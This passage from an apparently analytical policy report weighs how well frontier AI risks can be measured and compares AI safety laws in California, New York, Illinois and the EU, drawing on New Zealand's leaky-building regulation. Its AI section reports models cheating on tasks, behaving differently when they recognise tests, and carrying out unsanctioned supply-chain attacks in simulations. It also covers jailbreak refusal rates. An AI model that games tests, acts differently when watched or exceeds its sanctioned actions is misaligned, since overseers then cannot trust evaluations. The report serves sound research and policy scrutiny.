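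### Outcomes that appear too late

A rule that sets a result protects people only if someone can check the result, or an early proxy for it, in time to act. In New Zealand, inspectors had no such proxy, and the leaks came to light years after they had approved the house, often after the builder's company had closed. The rule therefore could not stop a bad design, and it could rarely punish the people who had used it.

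Delay also multiplies the damage, because builders keep repeating the mistake. If they put up $n$ faulty homes a year, the damage takes $a$ years to appear and officials take another $b$ years to respond, then

$$\text{faulty homes} = n \times (a + b)$$

The 2009 consensus figure works out at about 2,500 failed homes a year, which cost about NZ$670 million to repair. If the damage takes five years to appear and officials take six more to respond, builders will have built 27,500 faulty homes. If an early check reveals the fault within a year and officials respond within another year, the total is 5,000. An AI developer can release a flawed model to millions of users at once, so a delay of even a few months could matter more than it does in construction.

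Early proxies for leaks were available. Before the cladding goes on, an inspector can see whether a wall has flashings and a drained cavity, and a laboratory can spray a sample wall with water. The spray test is less informative about joints that open as a house ages, so the visible features were probably the better proxy. American regulators had used proxies for Giardia in drinking water, having suppliers monitor cloudiness and disinfectant instead of counting parasites. New Zealand set the goal of preventing leaks but did not require equivalent checks.

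Performance standards can fail even where regulators can measure performance, as Cary Coglianese explains in The Regulatory Review's *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* (2017). Firms may cheat on the measure, as Volkswagen did, or satisfy it in ways that defeat its purpose.

A standard can also achieve one goal at the expense of another. American regulators required child-resistant medicine bottles, but many adults found them so hard to open that they left the caps off, which put children at risk again. Early airbag tests used dummies the size of an average man, and airbags that passed endangered children and smaller adults. Regulators eventually improved the test in both cases, but New Zealand's inspectors had no routine test to improve.

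Coglianese does not conclude that performance standards are worse than the alternatives, and accepts that they may be the best choice in some settings.

### The 2004 reforms and the changes of 2025–26

Hunn and colleagues wanted to keep a code based on goals, as did a parliamentary inquiry in 2003. The Building Act 2004 kept it but added checks on those who approve buildings. Every organisation that issues building consents now needs accreditation, which covers its technical skills, resources and procedures. Private firms could still apply, but several years later all 69 accredited organisations were councils.

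The published recipes also became more detailed. The revised recipe for exterior walls scores a design on features such as wind exposure, height, eaves and decks, and requires a drained cavity behind most claddings when the score is high. An inspector can check these features before anyone moves in. The recipes also went back to treated timber for exterior wall framing. Peter Mumford's thesis, *Enhancing Performance-Based Regulation*, describes the new regime as still performance-based but more conservative. Even so, BRANZ (2020) reported that several recent studies had found leaks in houses less than ten years old.

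The government has since loosened some controls. By September 2026 it had removed the consent requirement for granny flats and made it easier to use building products certified overseas, according to the New Zealand Government's *Speech* (2026). In 2025 it set targets for prompt inspections, and in the June quarter of 2026 inspectors completed 97.8% of about 87,000 inspections within three working days. This figure measures how soon inspectors come, not whether they find faults. Hunn and colleagues had warned that judging council staff on speed encouraged the wrong behaviour.

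The rules on who pays may also change. The New Zealand Government's *Landmark bill to improve the building system and boost growth* (2026) describes a bill that passed its first reading in July and would make each party liable only for its own share of a defect. In the earlier example, the council would owe $40,000, and the owner would lose the other $160,000 unless insurance covered it. The bill would therefore require warranties for most new homes and for renovations costing $100,000 or more, and would require designers and engineers to have liability insurance.

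This could provide some of the accountability that May found missing, because an insurer that must pay for defects has a reason to check a builder's work early. But one faulty method can produce thousands of claims at once. The builders' warranty scheme in Vancouver collapsed after the leaks there, and insurers in New Zealand stopped covering private certifiers, which put many certifiers out of work.

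## How well frontier AI risk can be measured

Unlike New Zealand's building inspectors, people who evaluate frontier AI have many tests, but most of these measure what a model can do, which is several steps away from how much harm it will cause. A simple formula sets out the steps:

$$\text{expected harm per year} = N \times p \times (1-s) \times H$$

For misuse, $N$ is the number of attacks people attempt each year with the model's help, $p$ is the chance that an attack would succeed if the model had no safeguards, $s$ is the share of those successes that safeguards prevent, and $H$ is the average harm from a successful attack. For unintended harm, $N$ is the number of occasions on which the model could take a seriously harmful action, and $p$ is the chance that it does.

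A capability test helps estimate $p$ but does not determine it. A model that answers expert questions may be of little use to a novice, and a model that could sabotage its user's work may rarely do so.

### Breaking into a simulated network

Hacking is the easiest AI capability to measure. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds "cyber ranges", simulated computer networks that a model tries to break into without human help. In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average.

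AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gave the results for three OpenAI models. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports the times and costs.

| Model | Runs that solved the range | Median time | Median cost |
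|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs on this network, which puts its success rate there above 78% with 95% confidence. Few measurements in AI safety are that clear, but this one applies to a single network that had a configuration error and no staff defending it. AISI had also switched off the model's cyber safeguards, so the result is evidence about $p$, not about the risk from the public version.

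A handful of runs can reveal a large jump in capability but not a modest improvement. Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded six times, up from three for the earlier version. If the two versions were equally capable, the newer one would still lead by at least that much about 18% of the time by chance.

The security company Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra succeeded much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol on its challenges using real software and hardware. The success rate rose from 14% to 63% at the easy level, from 15% to 30% at the medium level and from 17% to 39% at the hard level. Neither model solved any challenge at the top level, "Elite". Both models did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, which suggests that the levels only loosely match how difficult the challenges are for a model.

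Tests also become less informative as models improve. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says Mythos was the first model to complete every task in Cybench, a widely used set of hacking problems. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on another test, ExploitBench, but only 39% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. Once a model gets a perfect score, the test gives only a lower bound on its capability and cannot distinguish it from a stronger successor.

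Forecasts of AI cyber capability have quickly become outdated. AISI tracks the length of cyber task that models can complete reliably, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every 8 months, and in February 2026 it revised the figure to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. In a year, the length would grow 2.8-fold under the first estimate and 5.9-fold under the second. Newer models then exceeded the second estimate.

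A model's failure on a test is weaker evidence than a success, because the testers may not have drawn out its full ability, a problem called under-elicitation. AISI's February estimate assumed a budget of 2.5 million tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes, but AISI let some models use 100 million on The Last Ones. An attacker with a bigger budget or better tools might succeed where a tester failed. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures therefore do not show that nobody could use it to break into such a network.

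### Helping novices in a laboratory

AI models do well on written biology tests, but making a dangerous virus takes practical skill. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest randomized trial so far of whether models help with the practical part.

The study's 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little or no laboratory experience. They worked alone for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 on five tasks that together resemble producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Of these, 77 participants, chosen at random, had the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers. The other 76 had only the internet. The people who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

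Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five tasks, including growing cells (69% against 55%), but none of these differences was statistically significant in the full sample. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.6.

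The trial's result is good evidence against a very large effect from mid-2025 models, but weak evidence that they had no effect. With so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks. A trial would need roughly 700 participants to have a 90% chance of detecting a rise in the completion rate from 6.6% to 13.2%.

Before the trial began, biologists and experienced forecasters predicted that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group would finish the core tasks. They overestimated the AI group's success about fivefold. Quantitative risk models depend on expert predictions like these, which researchers can rarely check.

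The result may have been lower because participants did not draw out the models' full capabilities. They had four hours of training in using AI models, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture for a model to examine. But participants who used the models more were no more successful at growing cells, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. The trial also did not test obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory or combining the steps. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as a worst case, and developers have since replaced all the models tested.

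### Behaviour in tests and in real use

To assess the risk of unintended harm, testers need to know what a model will do as well as what it can do. In September 2026 AISI reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on the software supply chain more often than earlier OpenAI models. But models increasingly recognise tests. In November METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, published a study by Girit, Hariharan and Shor in its *Notes*. They examined 19 tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developer intends) and 36 tests of capability, and found that recent models are getting better at telling the two kinds apart, often because something in the test looks fake.

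Volkswagen's software detected the emissions test and made the car run cleaner, so the test understated real emissions. Tests of AI models can either understate or overstate risk. OpenAI's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in tests and in similar real tasks. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's true purpose shifted its results substantially, and telling it a false purpose shifted them substantially in the opposite direction.

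The forum post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a quick experiment in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated less when told it was being tested. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but the rate fell to 7% after peralice added a sentence saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The added sentence hinted at the purpose of the test, so the result is compatible with Hsu and Arnesen's.

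Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2 found signs in 43% of transcripts that awareness of a test had shaped one of the model's choices, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) criticises the company for estimating neither the size nor the direction of the effect. The effect could be large. If an audit found misbehaviour in 1% of transcripts, and the model behaved well in the affected 43% only because it recognised a test, the rate in real use could be as high as 44%. The true figure is probably much lower, but the audit alone cannot show that.

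European regulators could allow for measurement error in portable exhaust analysers because they knew roughly how large it was. Nobody can yet set a similar allowance for AI models recognising that they are being tested. Monitoring models in real use avoids this problem, and OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes combining it with fixed tests and adversarial audits. However, monitoring detects only what has already happened, and outsiders usually cannot see the data.

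### Safeguards, attempts and harm

Evidence on safeguards comes mostly from developers. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a test of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share that got through fell nearly fivefold, from 41% to 8.5%.

But an attacker can try again, and if each try had an independent 8.5% chance of success, ten tries would have a 59% chance of at least one success. Real tries are not independent, since the same trick may fail every time and OpenAI watches high-risk accounts more closely. The refusal rate per request is therefore a poor estimate of $s$, which depends on whether a persistent attacker eventually gets enough help to succeed.

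Attackers can also use open-weight models, which anyone can run because their developers have published the weights, the numbers that make a model work. According to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, AISI found that these models trail the best closed ones in cyber capability by four to seven months, and that users can easily bypass their safeguards. Strong safeguards on a closed model may therefore delay some attacks by months rather than prevent them.

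No test of a model can measure how many people will attempt an attack or how much damage a successful one would do, so analysts have to estimate both from records of past attacks. Records of cybercrime are plentiful, but most of the attackers they describe lacked today's models. Almost no records exist for attacks with engineered viruses, and none exist for a catastrophe caused by an AI system acting on its own.

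### Research acceleration at Anthropic

Some developers treat faster AI research as a warning sign because, though not harmful in itself, it could produce dangerous capabilities before anyone has tests or safeguards for them. Anthropic's safety framework sets a threshold at progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. As Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the threshold is met only if the company observes or expects that speed and AI is a plausible cause.

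From August to October 2026, METR staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use, and held about 15 interviews. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the figures behind this estimate.

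| Estimate of the speed-up | Factor |
|---|---|
| Growth of a combined benchmark score | 1.9 (95% range 1.5–2.8) |
| The same, under other choices of analysis | 1.1–2.9 |
| The same, with models from all developers included | 1.4 |

According to Lorica (2026) in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration.

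Readers of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) cannot check most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to METR, Anthropic redacted it because it could help competitors speed up. METR could still publish its main conclusions and list the important evidence it had to withhold. It added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing everything would not have settled the question.

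The threshold of 2 lies inside the 95% range, so whether it has been met depends on whether one uses the lower bound, the best estimate or the upper bound. In the public version of an August document, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low but thought the company had plausibly already crossed its threshold. In an amended securities filing of 10 November, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed.

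Other measures of acceleration are weaker. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–24. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that this implies each researcher's output had more than doubled, but colleagues disagreed with the assumptions. In May, METR (2026) found that a survey of Anthropic staff provided little evidence about risk, partly because the sample was small and people tend to misjudge how much AI helps them.

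### From benchmark scores to yearly losses

Several research groups now try to estimate the whole chain in numbers. The most detailed public attempt is *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), by Murray, Quarks and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI and elsewhere. They modelled nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states.

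For each one they estimated the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success and the damage per success. To estimate the chance of success, they split an attack into steps, estimated the probability of each step given that the attacker had completed the one before, and multiplied the probabilities, as nuclear engineers do with an event tree. The starting values, for attackers with little or no AI, came from past cases and threat reports.

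To add AI, Murray and colleagues asked experts how much a model with a given benchmark score would help an attacker. For example, an expert might estimate that an attacker would complete a certain step 20% of the time without AI, 30% with a model that can solve a moderately hard benchmark task and 45% with one that can solve the hardest. For each question, experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between those two values. They then discussed their estimates in a workshop and answered the questions again.

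Collecting estimates from experts is slow. The team approached 43 experts, but only nine took part, and they covered just one of the nine scenarios, which required 50 estimates from each person. For the other eight scenarios, the team used a language model to simulate five experts.

A simulation combined the experts' answers. It picked one expert at random, drew a value for each factor from that expert's ranges, multiplied the values and repeated the process many times. The result is a range of possible yearly losses instead of a single figure.

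The estimated loss was higher with the best AI of late 2025 than without AI in seven of the nine scenarios, and lower in the other two. Murray and colleagues think the two decreases were partly because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges for attackers with AI than the ranges for attackers without it. Cutting off a long upper tail lowers the average, so part of the apparent decrease came from overconfidence.

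Human and simulated experts' probability estimates differed by less than 6% on average. Their estimates of the number of attackers and the damage differed much more, and the humans' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate.

### How uncertainty multiplies

An example shows why the totals are so uncertain. Suppose analysts estimate yearly losses from AI-assisted attacks on power companies, and combine capability, help and safeguards into a single chance of success. Each range below has a 90% chance of containing the true value.

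| Factor | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 2 | 10 | 50 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| Damage per success | $10 million | $100 million | $1 billion |

The middle values give $10 \times 0.01 \times \$100$ million, or $10 million a year. The low values give $20,000, and the high values give $5 billion.

Those extremes overstate the uncertainty if the factors are independent, because they are unlikely all to be low or all high at once. If the logarithm of each factor follows a bell curve, the ranges combine like the sides of a right-angled triangle. With $F_i$ as the ratio of each high value to its middle value,

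$$\log_{10} F = \sqrt{(\log_{10} 5)^2 + (\log_{10} 10)^2 + (\log_{10} 10)^2} \approx 1.58$$

so $F$ is about 38. The 90% range for the total runs from about $260,000 to $380 million a year. The average is about $110 million, eleven times the middle estimate, because a few very bad outcomes dominate it. If the factors rise together, for instance because skilled attackers both succeed more often and do more damage, the range is wider still.

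Better AI tests alone would leave much of this uncertainty in place. Even if analysts knew the chance of success exactly, the total could still be about 17 times higher or lower than its middle estimate, because the number of attempts and the damage would remain uncertain. A regulator who wanted a usable total would have to fund records of attacks and losses as well as tests of models.

### Useful numbers or false precision

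Murray and colleagues argue that rough numerical estimates of risk are worth having now. Most developers' safety frameworks link capability levels to safeguards, which does not show how much the safeguards reduce the risk or whether that is enough. Published numbers also let experts see exactly where they disagree, which is harder with a verbal description. For example, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) discusses Anthropic's claim that the risk of sabotage by two of its models was "very low but not negligible". Two people could both accept that phrase while one meant 1 in 1,000 and the other 1 in a million.

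The risk model's creators advise against using its exact numbers for decisions. Its scale for the Cybench benchmark stops at the hardest task it includes, which AI models have since passed, so the experts never estimated what today's strongest systems would add. The experts' stated confidence was also unreliable. Some gave wide ranges when they were far from the group's view, as they should, but others barely did. One gave a value for an AI-assisted attacker that was a third of the value without AI, apparently because they ignored the starting figure. Reviewers of the first nuclear risk study had similar doubts about its error bounds, even though that study could use failure records for pumps and valves.

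A comparison can be useful even when the estimate of total risk is unreliable, as with small changes to a nuclear plant. If a new safeguard halves an attack's chance of success and changes nothing else, the expected loss halves whether it was $1 million or $1 billion. The biology trial also produced a useful upper bound, about 2.6, on how much mid-2025 models helped with a typical task. Neither kind of number would support a law capping the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe.

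### Grading four kinds of risk

The table grades how well each kind of risk can be measured, using the four tests of a mature measure. The grades are judgements, and another reader of the same evidence might set some of them one step higher or lower.

| Risk | Valid | Repeatable | Hard to game | Predicts harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber misuse | Fair: whole attacks, but no active defenders | Good: repeated runs agree | Fair: new ranges are hard to memorise but last only months | Weak: nobody has calibrated scores against losses |
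| Biological misuse | Fair: real laboratory work, but only parts of the task | Weak: one large trial with nine successes | Fair: a plan fixed in advance and blinded assessors | Weak: almost no attacks to compare |
| Loss of control | Weak: models act differently in tests and real use | Weak: one added sentence can change the result | Weak: models can recognise tests | Weak: only minor incidents to compare |
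| Automated AI research | Fair: mostly tasks with clear answers | Weak: 1.1 to 2.9, depending on the analysis | Weak: the developer controls the evidence | Weak: the link from speed to harm is a matter of argument |

Cyber misuse has the most mature measures, and its weak grade is the easiest to improve. Attacks are common, so researchers could check whether losses rise after higher-scoring models become available. They would have to account for improved defences, which the same models may also help to build.

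Measuring the risk of biological misuse requires larger trials with current models. Hong and colleagues published their results six months after their last session, and OpenAI and Anthropic had each released a new model before that session. A regulator could shorten the delay by keeping a laboratory and a pool of volunteers ready, though each trial would still take weeks.

Limited access is the main obstacle to measuring automated AI research. METR needed weeks inside one company to produce an estimate whose range includes values on both sides of the threshold, and outsiders cannot reproduce it. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the measurement may also get harder.

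Loss of control gets the lowest grades, and outside review has so far done little to raise them. The *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, though it asked for no redactions. More access would help, but it would not solve the problem of test awareness. When a new model scores better on an alignment test, evaluators often cannot tell whether it has become safer or better at recognising the test.

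## Frontier AI laws in force: California, New York, Illinois and the European Union

Four jurisdictions have passed safety laws for frontier AI even though researchers can't yet measure its main risks well. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) was the first in the United States. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) reports that Governor Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025. New York's governor signed the final version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois's governor signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) in July 2026. The European Union's AI Act dates from 2024, and a code of practice explains how developers of the most capable models can comply with it.

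Illinois lawmakers estimated that California, New York and Illinois account for roughly 40% of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026). *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) describes the state laws as a de facto national standard, because frontier developers will operate in those states anyway.

| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
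| Training computation | Above 10²⁶ operations | Same | Same | Above 10²⁵, or the Commission designates the model |
| Revenue test for the main duties | Above $500 million a year | Same | Same | None |
| Start date | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit in 2028 | Duties in August 2025, enforcement in August 2026 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

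In December 2026, therefore, only the Californian and European duties have taken effect.

The European fines are much larger. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, a 3% fine would be $600 million, or 600 times California's maximum for one violation. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) adds that the European Commission can demand documents, get access to a model for testing and require the developer to reduce the model's risks. The states rely on civil penalties and cannot block a model's release on the grounds that it is too dangerous.

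The thresholds also leave gaps. A new company with a very capable model but little revenue would not need a safety framework in any of the three states. Computation is also a poor measure of danger when training methods improve. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), critics of SB 1047, an earlier Californian bill that the governor vetoed, warned that a fixed threshold could miss smaller models that reach worrying capabilities through more efficient training. Suppose a model takes 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train, and methods become three times as efficient each year. After one year, a developer could match the model with 10²⁶ operations, which is no longer above the state threshold. After three years, the developer would need about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations, still just above the European threshold.

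### What developers have to do

The main duty in all three states is to write, publish and follow a safety framework, so a developer that doesn't follow its own framework violates the law. The text of SB 53 in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) requires a framework to describe how the developer approaches ten topics. These include the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards that apply, the protection of model weights and the risks of using models inside the company.

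The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is worded slightly more strictly, requiring developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each topic. But none of the three laws specifies where a threshold should lie or how well a safeguard must work.

The AI Act requires developers of models with "systemic risk" to test them, assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The safety and security chapter of the code of practice turns these duties into ten commitments. Signing the code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Meta refused to sign in July 2025.

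| Duty | Where | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Write a safety framework and follow it | All four | Process-based |
| Assess severe risks and apply safeguards | All four | Process-based |
| Summarise risks from internal use for the state, normally every three months | Three states | Process-based |
| Hire an independent auditor every year | Illinois | Process-based |
| Define risk tiers and decide whether the risk is acceptable | EU code | Process-based, with limits that the developer sets |
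| Publish specified facts about each new model | Three states | Prescriptive |
| Report serious incidents by a deadline | All four | Prescriptive |
| File a statement of ownership | New York, Illinois | Prescriptive |
| Give staff an anonymous way to report dangers | California, Illinois | Prescriptive |
| Mitigate systemic risks and keep the model adequately secure | EU Act | Outcome-based, with no stated level |

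Nearly all of the duties that concern the safety of the model itself are process-based, as one might expect, since outputs are so hard to measure. The prescriptive duties mostly specify what a developer must report, to whom and when, and none requires every model to have a particular safeguard.

The clearest fixed rules are the deadlines for reporting incidents. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it. New York and Illinois give them 72 hours once they have reason to believe one has occurred. All three states require developers to warn the authorities within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The European code allows 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

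The state laws define a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. This definition establishes which harms count but sets no limit on how likely they may be, so a developer could treat a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 as acceptable without contradicting it.

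New York came close to enacting an outcome-based duty. The bill its legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited developers from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The final version dropped the prohibition and cut the maximum penalties by 90%. The prohibition would have been hard to enforce before a disaster, but it would have given the Attorney General grounds to challenge a release that complied with a weak framework.

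### Risk tiers in the European code

The European code comes closest to requiring a limit on risk. For each systemic risk, a developer must define measurable tiers, based at least partly on the model's capabilities, including at least one tier the model has not reached. The developer must explain how it uses the tiers to decide whether the risk is acceptable, and must include a safety margin. If the risk is not acceptable, the developer may not go ahead until it has reduced the risk.

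For the power-grid hazard, a developer might put a model in the first tier if it can find known flaws in substation software, and in the second if it can complete a whole simulated attack without help. It might then release a second-tier model only if its safeguards stop 99 of every 100 simulated attacks. An inspector could check whether the safeguards meet that threshold, but the developer chose it, and a rival could require only 90.

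California's law allows but does not require a framework to include "multiple-tiered thresholds". The European code also covers more kinds of harm. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares nine laws, bills and voluntary schemes, notes that the EU includes large-scale manipulation and violations of rights, which the American laws leave out.

The state laws make more information public than the European rules do. A large developer must post its framework on its website, though it may redact trade secrets and security details. European signatories give their frameworks to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. They need to publish only a summary, and only when doing so helps to reduce the risk.

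### The Illinois audit

Of the three states, only Illinois requires an independent audit. CSIS reports that California's legislature added a similar requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 but later removed it, and that New York dropped one after fierce opposition.

Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor can see unredacted documents but may have to read them at the developer's office without taking notes. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on its findings. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it.

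The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law, which includes following its own framework, but does not have to judge whether that framework is strict enough. So a developer with a lax framework could pass, while a more ambitious competitor could fail for missing one of its own targets. The developer also chooses its auditor, and the Act requires auditors to have "demonstrated competence" but sets up no body to accredit them. New Zealand's councils and private certifiers had a similar problem when they approved new claddings without criteria for judging them.

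### Who can tighten the rules

The four laws provide several ways to change the obligations, but most of them affect only who is covered or what they report.

| Mechanism | What it can change | Can it raise the required level of safety? |
|---|---|---|
| California's yearly review of definitions | Coverage, if the legislature agrees | No |
| New York's power to make rules | Reporting and publication | No |
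| Yearly recommendations in New York and Illinois | Anything, if the legislature agrees | Only through a new law |
| Commission's power to change the EU threshold | Coverage | No |
| Revised EU code or new European standards | Tests, safeguards and criteria for accepting risk | Yes |
| Commission order to one developer | That developer's safeguards | Yes, for that developer |
| Developer's revision of its framework | Its own thresholds and safeguards | Yes, but it can also lower it |

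From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must review each year whether the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer still fit the technology. It must consider whether outsiders could verify who is covered. The department can only make recommendations, so the computation threshold will stay at 10²⁶ until the legislature changes it.

New York gave a new office in its Department of Financial Services the power to write rules. These may add reporting and publication requirements, for example by specifying what a developer must disclose after an incident. The office could use this power to gather the evidence needed for stricter rules, although the Act doesn't direct it to do so.

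The Commission itself can change the 10²⁵ threshold to keep pace with more efficient training methods and hardware, unless the European Parliament or the member states object. This power avoids the kind of dispute that arose over diesel cars, when three cities argued that the Commission had no power to change an emission limit. But the Commission may raise the threshold as well as lower it, and raising it would release some developers from their duties.

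Only the European law provides a way to tighten safety requirements for the whole industry without new legislation. The AI Office can organise a revision of the code, for example to require larger safety margins once tests improve. European standards bodies may eventually write standards to replace the code, and developers that follow them will be presumed to comply with the Act. The Act also requires tests that reflect "the state of the art", so the tests that satisfied it in 2025 may not satisfy it in 2028. This resembles a technology-based standard, but it applies to the quality of the testing rather than the level of risk.

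No deadline forces any of this to happen. Developers had a reason to finish the original code because the Commission could have imposed common rules if it was not ready by August 2025. No such threat applies to later revisions. The people who revise the code will also know that companies could refuse to sign a stricter one.

None of the four laws has an anti-backsliding clause for safety. The nearest equivalent limits when federal rules can replace state ones. California may let developers report incidents under a federal standard instead of its own only if the federal standard is at least substantially equivalent, and it must withdraw the permission if that stops being true. Illinois also requires the federal standard to include comparable audits.

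### How developers change their own frameworks

Because the laws let developers set their own thresholds and safeguards, most changes in the level of safety will come from developers revising their frameworks. The three states require a large developer to review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The developer doesn't need anyone's approval, and the procedure is the same whether the change makes the framework stricter or weaker.

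Google DeepMind strengthened its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. The company had previously reviewed safety cases before publicly releasing models that reached certain dangerous capabilities. The new version extended these reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly accelerate AI research. It also added a threshold for models that could manipulate people on a large scale.

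In February 2026, Anthropic weakened a central commitment in its Responsible Scaling Policy. Since 2023, the policy had said that the company would pause training if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. Version 3 replaced this with measures that Anthropic would take on its own and a stricter set that it recommended for the whole industry. The company argued that if careful developers paused alone, less careful ones would set the pace. It also said that tests often could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. The same revision gave the public more information by introducing regular risk reports, some of which outsiders review.

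California's law could not have prevented this change and may not have applied to it. In December 2025, Anthropic had published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy SB 53 and said that the Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary. This is a sensible way for a company to limit its legal risk, but it means that a developer can keep its most ambitious promises out of the document that the state enforces. A law that punishes broken promises gives developers a reason to do so.

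Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research shows how much depends on the developer's judgement. In November 2026 the company said it had met the threshold, based on expected rather than observed progress. When measurements are uncertain, a trigger based on expectations lets a developer act before the evidence is conclusive, but it is very hard for anyone else to check. METR thought the company had plausibly crossed the threshold by August, but no regulator had the power to decide which of them was right.

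SB 53 prohibits materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that are reasonable and made in good faith. When an estimate's plausible range spans a threshold, this exception could cover either a statement that the true value is above the threshold or a statement that it is below.

### The first year in California

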